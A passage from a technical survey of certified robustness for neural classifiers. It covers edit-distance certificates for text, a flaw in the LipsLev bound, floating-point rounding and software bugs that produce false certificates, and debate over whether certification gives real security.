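Huang and colleagues report that the two adaptive methods raise the mean radius by over 50% on average, but only AdaptDel+ exceeds that figure. It gains 71% over CERT-ED, while AdaptDel gains 23%. Some of AdaptDel+'s advantage may come simply from deleting more words. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate to 95%, its mean radius on spam rose from 6.25 to 11.58 with almost no loss of accuracy. A fixed rate of 95% would have been a fairer comparison than 90%.

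RoBERTa without smoothing is 93.5% accurate on IMDB and 69.3% on Yelp, so deletion lowers accuracy by five or six points on IMDB and by more than ten on Yelp, where the classifier must distinguish five ratings. Deletion also shortens the copies, so they are faster to process. Certifying an IMDB review took 2.9 seconds with AdaptDel and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

### A Lipschitz constant in edit distance

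A Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that Levenshtein distance is a metric, and Brau and colleagues define robustness for any metric. If one edit can reduce the winning class's lead by at most G, a lead of g guarantees that the prediction stays the same after any number of edits below g/G.

LipsLev (Abad Rocamora et al.) applies this to a convolutional network that reads characters. The network turns each character into a vector, applies filters to windows of q neighbouring characters, passes the results through ReLUs, sums them over all positions and computes the logits.

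Inside the network, sequences consist of arbitrary vectors, so counting edits is not meaningful. LipsLev instead compares sequences with ERP distance, which aligns two sequences to minimize the sum of the distances between paired vectors and the norms of unpaired ones. One character edit therefore changes the embedded sequence by at most M, which is the largest embedding norm or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.

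A filter multiplies the vectors in its window by matrices K₁, …, K_q. Each vector appears in q windows and is multiplied by a different matrix in each, so changing a vector by v changes the outputs by at most (‖K₁‖ + ⋯ + ‖K_q‖)·‖v‖ in total. The published bound is the product of M, the sums of matrix norms for all the layers, and the norm of the difference between two classes' final weights.

This reasoning is correct for replaced characters but fails for some insertions and deletions. An added character also separates characters that used to share a window, and ERP distance does not measure this. For example, inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the ERP distance but changes every window that crosses it.

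A counterexample needs one filter, two letters and a final weight of 1. Let a = 1 and b = −1, and give a filter of width 10 the weights

−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1.

In a long alternating text, ababab…, every full window gives zero. Adding a second b beside one in the middle makes five of the windows that cross this point give 10, 6, 6, 2 and 2, and the ReLU removes the negative results of the others. The score rises by 26, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 20, the sum of the absolute weights (10) times the distance between the two embeddings (2).

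A correct bound must allow for a change in every window that spans an insertion, so for wide filters it may be several times larger than the published one. The published certificates are therefore proven only for substitutions, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues present them as covering insertions and deletions too.

The experiments used filters of width 5 for SST-2 and 10 for the other collections. For single edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked every text that one edit could produce, which gives the exact share of predictions that are both correct and robust. For each collection, the table shows the version of LipsLev with the highest certified share at one edit. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts.

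| Data | Standard accuracy | Robust, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

LipsLev never certifies a larger share of texts than the exhaustive check does, so the totals show no sign of false certificates, though individual certificates could still be wrong. On AG-News, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

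The constraint greatly lowers accuracy. On SST-2, ordinary training reached 86% to 89% validation accuracy, while LipsLev's networks reached 63% to 67%. Always giving the same answer would reach 55.7%. LipsLev does not cover transformers, partly because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and partly because transformers read tokens, and one changed character can alter how the text splits into tokens.

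### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Edits covered | Networks | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (Jia and colleagues) | listed substitutes, at every word | convolutional, LSTM, small attention models | one pass with intervals |
| ARC | programmed edits, limited in number | LSTMs and their variants | grows linearly with length |
| SAFER | listed substitutes | any | thousands of runs |
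| RanMASK | any substitutions | any | 5,000 runs |
| AdaptDel | any word insertions, deletions and substitutions | any | 5,000 runs |
| LipsLev | character substitutions; others claimed | convolutional | one run |

Deletion smoothing is the only method here that has a sound proof for arbitrary added and deleted words and works with any network. Interval methods give answers that are certain and need much less computation, but the network must be trained to suit them. LipsLev's radii are too small for most changes of wording, since replacing "good" with "fine" takes four character edits.

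The strength of a guarantee depends on which edits it covers as well as how many. AdaptDel's median certified region on IMDB holds about 10^15 texts, far fewer than the 10^31 versions of the median review that Jia and colleagues certify against. But AdaptDel's region includes any word in any position, whereas their boxes don't cover even one word from outside the lists. Protection against paraphrases requires covering many small changes at once, while protection against inserted text requires covering a few unrestricted ones.

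## What can still go wrong when a prediction is certified?

A certificate may be false even if the theorem behind it is correct, because the program that computes it rounds numbers, contains a mistake or draws an unlucky sample. A true certificate may still cover the wrong changes to the input, or give users more confidence than it justifies.

### Rounded numbers

The proofs in the earlier sections are about real numbers, but computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits, and double precision keeps about sixteen. Almost every operation rounds its result.

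In the running example, the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.3/(√2 × √2) = 0.15, which is exactly the true radius. In single precision, √2 × √2 comes out as about 1.9999999, so the computed radius is about 0.15000001. This certificate is false because it covers a few inputs just beyond the class boundary.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found that rounding errors left adversarial examples just inside the computed radius, both for linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula, and for a neural network checked by a prominent verifier. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always lies between them. Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't sound, because the error depends on the number of input features and operations.

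This protects the certifier's own calculation, but the network also rounds when it classifies an input. Jia and Rinard used numerical error to expose false certificates from two verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the network's output also depends on the order of operations. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

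Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, so a deployed network may give different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues proved that correct bounds on a network computed with real numbers need not contain the outputs of the deployed one. They also built networks for which every verifier they tested gave wrong results. Verifying with exact arithmetic does not help, because the result still describes the real-number network.

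### Mistakes in the GloRo software

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo, which trains a network and certifies its answers with a product of layer norms.

One error was in the calculation of the norms, which repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. When the vector is very short, this addition makes the computed norm too small. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the result was about 6% too low.

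The second flaw was that the program ignored any rival class whose logit exactly equalled the highest one. If all the logits were equal, it certified the prediction at every radius, even though such an input lies on a class boundary. The third was that rounding could turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into zero, making the certified radius unlimited.

Tobler and colleagues prepared an MNIST network that triggered the first flaw, to show how serious its effects could be. The network had a standard accuracy of 98.45% and no robust training. The GloRo program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Yet they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The true share of correct and robust predictions was therefore at most about 13%.

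### Why a norm needs a bound from above

The GloRo program estimates the norm of a matrix M by power iteration. This method starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, which usually turns v further towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is then the stretching factor ‖Mv‖/‖v‖.

Power iteration approaches a matrix's norm from below, because the matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than its norm. Stopping early therefore gives a value that is too small, which makes the certified radius too large. This would happen even if the program had no bugs and never rounded.

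Gram iteration, which Delattre and co-workers introduced in 2023, computes an upper bound on a matrix's spectral norm. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After n replacements, it computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes the square root of the result n times. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the final value is never below the spectral norm of the original matrix. Repeated squaring makes the largest stretching factor dominate the others, so the bound tightens quickly.

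The table compares the two methods on a matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.9. Its norm is exactly 1. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Replacements | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

If a program underestimated the norm of each of ten layers as 0.985 instead of 1, the product would be 0.86 and the radius would be 16% too large. Power iteration can also miss the largest factor altogether. If it started from (0, 1), it would return 0.9 however long it ran.

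### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a formal specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then every input that produces this output keeps its class under all changes of ℓ2 length up to ε. The proof covers the code itself, so it rules out all three GloRo flaws. It assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the relation between the two matrix norms.

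The program computes with exact fractions, which is slow. Bounding the norms took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The norms are bounded only once per network, and checking each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds.

The program certified 95.40% of the MNIST images at radius 0.3 and 35.95% of the CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.141, counting only correct predictions. These figures are 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points below the GloRo program's, so the flaws seem to matter little for networks that nobody has manipulated.

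A greater limitation is that the verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms. The CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of just 57.7%. The program cannot certify networks like BRONet, which certified 70.6% of the images at the same radius.

### Allowing for the network's own rounding

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that the verified program can issue false certificates when the network runs in single precision. For the original networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual radii found none.

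Murray then altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding errors. At the usual radii, the search now found false certificates for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion-MNIST images (pictures of clothing) and 370 CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 cases made up 7.9% of that network's certificates. The altered MNIST network still had a standard accuracy of 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The main danger therefore comes from networks from untrustworthy sources.

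Using a larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this. Suppose a program rounds its input to one decimal place. It turns 0.149 into 0.1 and 0.151 into 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 becomes 0.1, which is 50 times as large. For inputs closer to 0.15 the factor is larger still, so no finite constant is enough. Murray instead keeps the constant of the real-number network and adds separate allowances for rounding. For each rival class, the certifier requires

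computed margin > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

Here L bounds how fast the margin over that rival can change, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds the rounding error in the margin at every changed input. A second version also runs the network in double precision and uses the measured values to reduce E₁ and E₂. The table gives certified accuracy with and without these allowances for rounding error.

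| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | With allowances | With measured allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is large only on CIFAR-10. The allowances grow with the length of the whole input vector, and CIFAR-10 inputs can be about 200 times as long as the changes being certified. A handwriting network with the same architecture lost less than one percentage point; its inputs are at most about 35 times as long as the changes.

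Murray also computed the norms in double precision while tracking the rounding error, which cut the time for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. The proofs are machine-checked, but the program that implements them is not. The method certifies nothing in half precision. It also excludes sigmoid and tanh, which round their results, so it does not yet apply to LSTMs.

Rounding doesn't rule out provably robust networks in principle. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs equal the smallest and largest values of the rounded function on that box.

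For real numbers, Baader and colleagues could only bring the interval bounds within a chosen tolerance of the exact ones, and Mirman and colleagues proved that exactness is sometimes impossible. Their proof relies on a continuous score, whereas a floating-point function can jump from one representable number to the next. Hwang and colleagues conclude that for any robust floating-point classifier, some network gives the same answers and has interval certificates for them. Like the earlier existence theorems, theirs does not show how to train such a network.

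### One error in a thousand

Randomized smoothing allows some false certificates by design. At the usual error rate of α = 0.001, the expected number over a million inputs could be as high as 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 63% after 1,000 inputs.

The actual number of false certificates is probably lower, because a certificate is false only if the vote count is unusually high and the classifier is close to the worst case, a half-space. The error is also usually small. In the running example with 100,000 noisy copies, a false certificate would exceed the true radius of 0.15 by about 0.0002 on average. On a test set of 10,000 images, false certificates add at most 0.1 percentage points to the expected certified accuracy.

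Someone who needs all million certificates to hold can choose a smaller α. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate error rates, so α = 10⁻⁹ keeps it at or below 0.001. In the running example, this lowers the typical radius from 0.148 to 0.146. Error rates also add up if a user runs the procedure ten times on the same input and keeps the largest radius, so the error rate for that input can rise from 0.1% to 1%.

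Abstentions should count as failures. If a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, abstains on 400, and gives correct, certified answers to 540 of the other 600, its certified accuracy is 54%, although it was right on 90% of the inputs it answered.

An attacker may also want only to make the classifier abstain. Suppose a Lipschitz classifier answers only when it can certify its input at radius ε. A change of length ε can lower the margin by up to √2·L·ε, so an input that barely qualified may no longer do so after the change. An input certified at radius 2ε has enough margin to qualify after any such change. Certified accuracy at 2ε therefore counts inputs on which no change of length up to ε can cause a wrong answer or an abstention.

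### Stable answers that are wrong

A correctly computed certificate can also guarantee that a wrong answer stays the same under small changes to the input. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the system is in use.

Stable errors can be common. One of Murray's networks separates two kinds of particle collision with a standard accuracy of 71.9%. Ignoring rounding, the certifier certified 82.9% of the test inputs, but only 62.7% of all test inputs were both certified and correct, so about a quarter of the certified answers were wrong.

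The perturbation set can also leave out changes that matter. In a 32 × 32 colour image whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the border by one pixel changes all three colour channels of 32 pixels, an ℓ2 distance of √96, or about 9.8. A person would hardly notice the difference, yet the distance is about 70 times the usual certified radius for CIFAR-10.

The perturbation set can also be too large. If a sentiment classifier has a certificate for any one-word substitution in "the film was good", it must give the same label to "the film was bad", so the certificate guarantees that one of the two labels is wrong. Allowing only listed synonyms reduces this risk, but the certificate then doesn't cover other substitutions.

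Even with a well-chosen distance, a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues observe that a radius of 2 might contain all the other samples in a dataset or none of them.

### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Papers often describe a certified radius as a distance within which no adversarial example exists. This assumes that the certified input is unaltered and correctly classified, but a deployed system cannot verify either condition. An adversarial example can itself be certified if it lies far enough inside the wrong class. They call this problem "detection without distinction", because clean and attacked inputs can both be certified.

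Some researchers also worry that attackers can learn from certificates where adversarial examples cannot be, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Operators who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other defences, although the usual certificates do not cover rotated images, tampering with the training process or theft of the model.

Cullen and colleagues concede that an attacker cannot alter the predicted class with a change no larger than the certified radius, and the best reply builds on this. The guarantee also applies from the received input back to the original. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε and the received input has a certificate of radius ε, the original lies inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same class.

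In the running example, suppose the system receives (1, −0.05). The score is 0.2 and the certified radius is 0.2/2 = 0.1. If nobody can change an input by more than 0.08, the network would also have assigned the original input to class 1. The certificate does not show whether anyone altered the input, but it proves that any such alteration did not change the answer. If the answer is wrong, the network would have made the same mistake on the original input.

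When the attacker's limit is known, a certificate at that radius proves that the attack had no effect, whereas a missing certificate may only mean that the bounds were loose. In that case, the presence of a certificate seems more reliable as evidence than its absence, although Cullen and colleagues suggest that absence may be the only reliable, actionable information.

The reply depends on knowing ε, but a certificate does not keep an attacker's changes within ε. Someone who can upload any image can make changes longer than 0.14. The argument is stronger when something outside the network limits the change, such as a sensor's known maximum error. Similarly, revealing certificates may guide an attacker who can leave the certified region, but it does not help one who cannot.

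Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They answer that a false sense of security could divert effort from other defences. This prediction about how operators behave is plausible, but they report no measurements of it.
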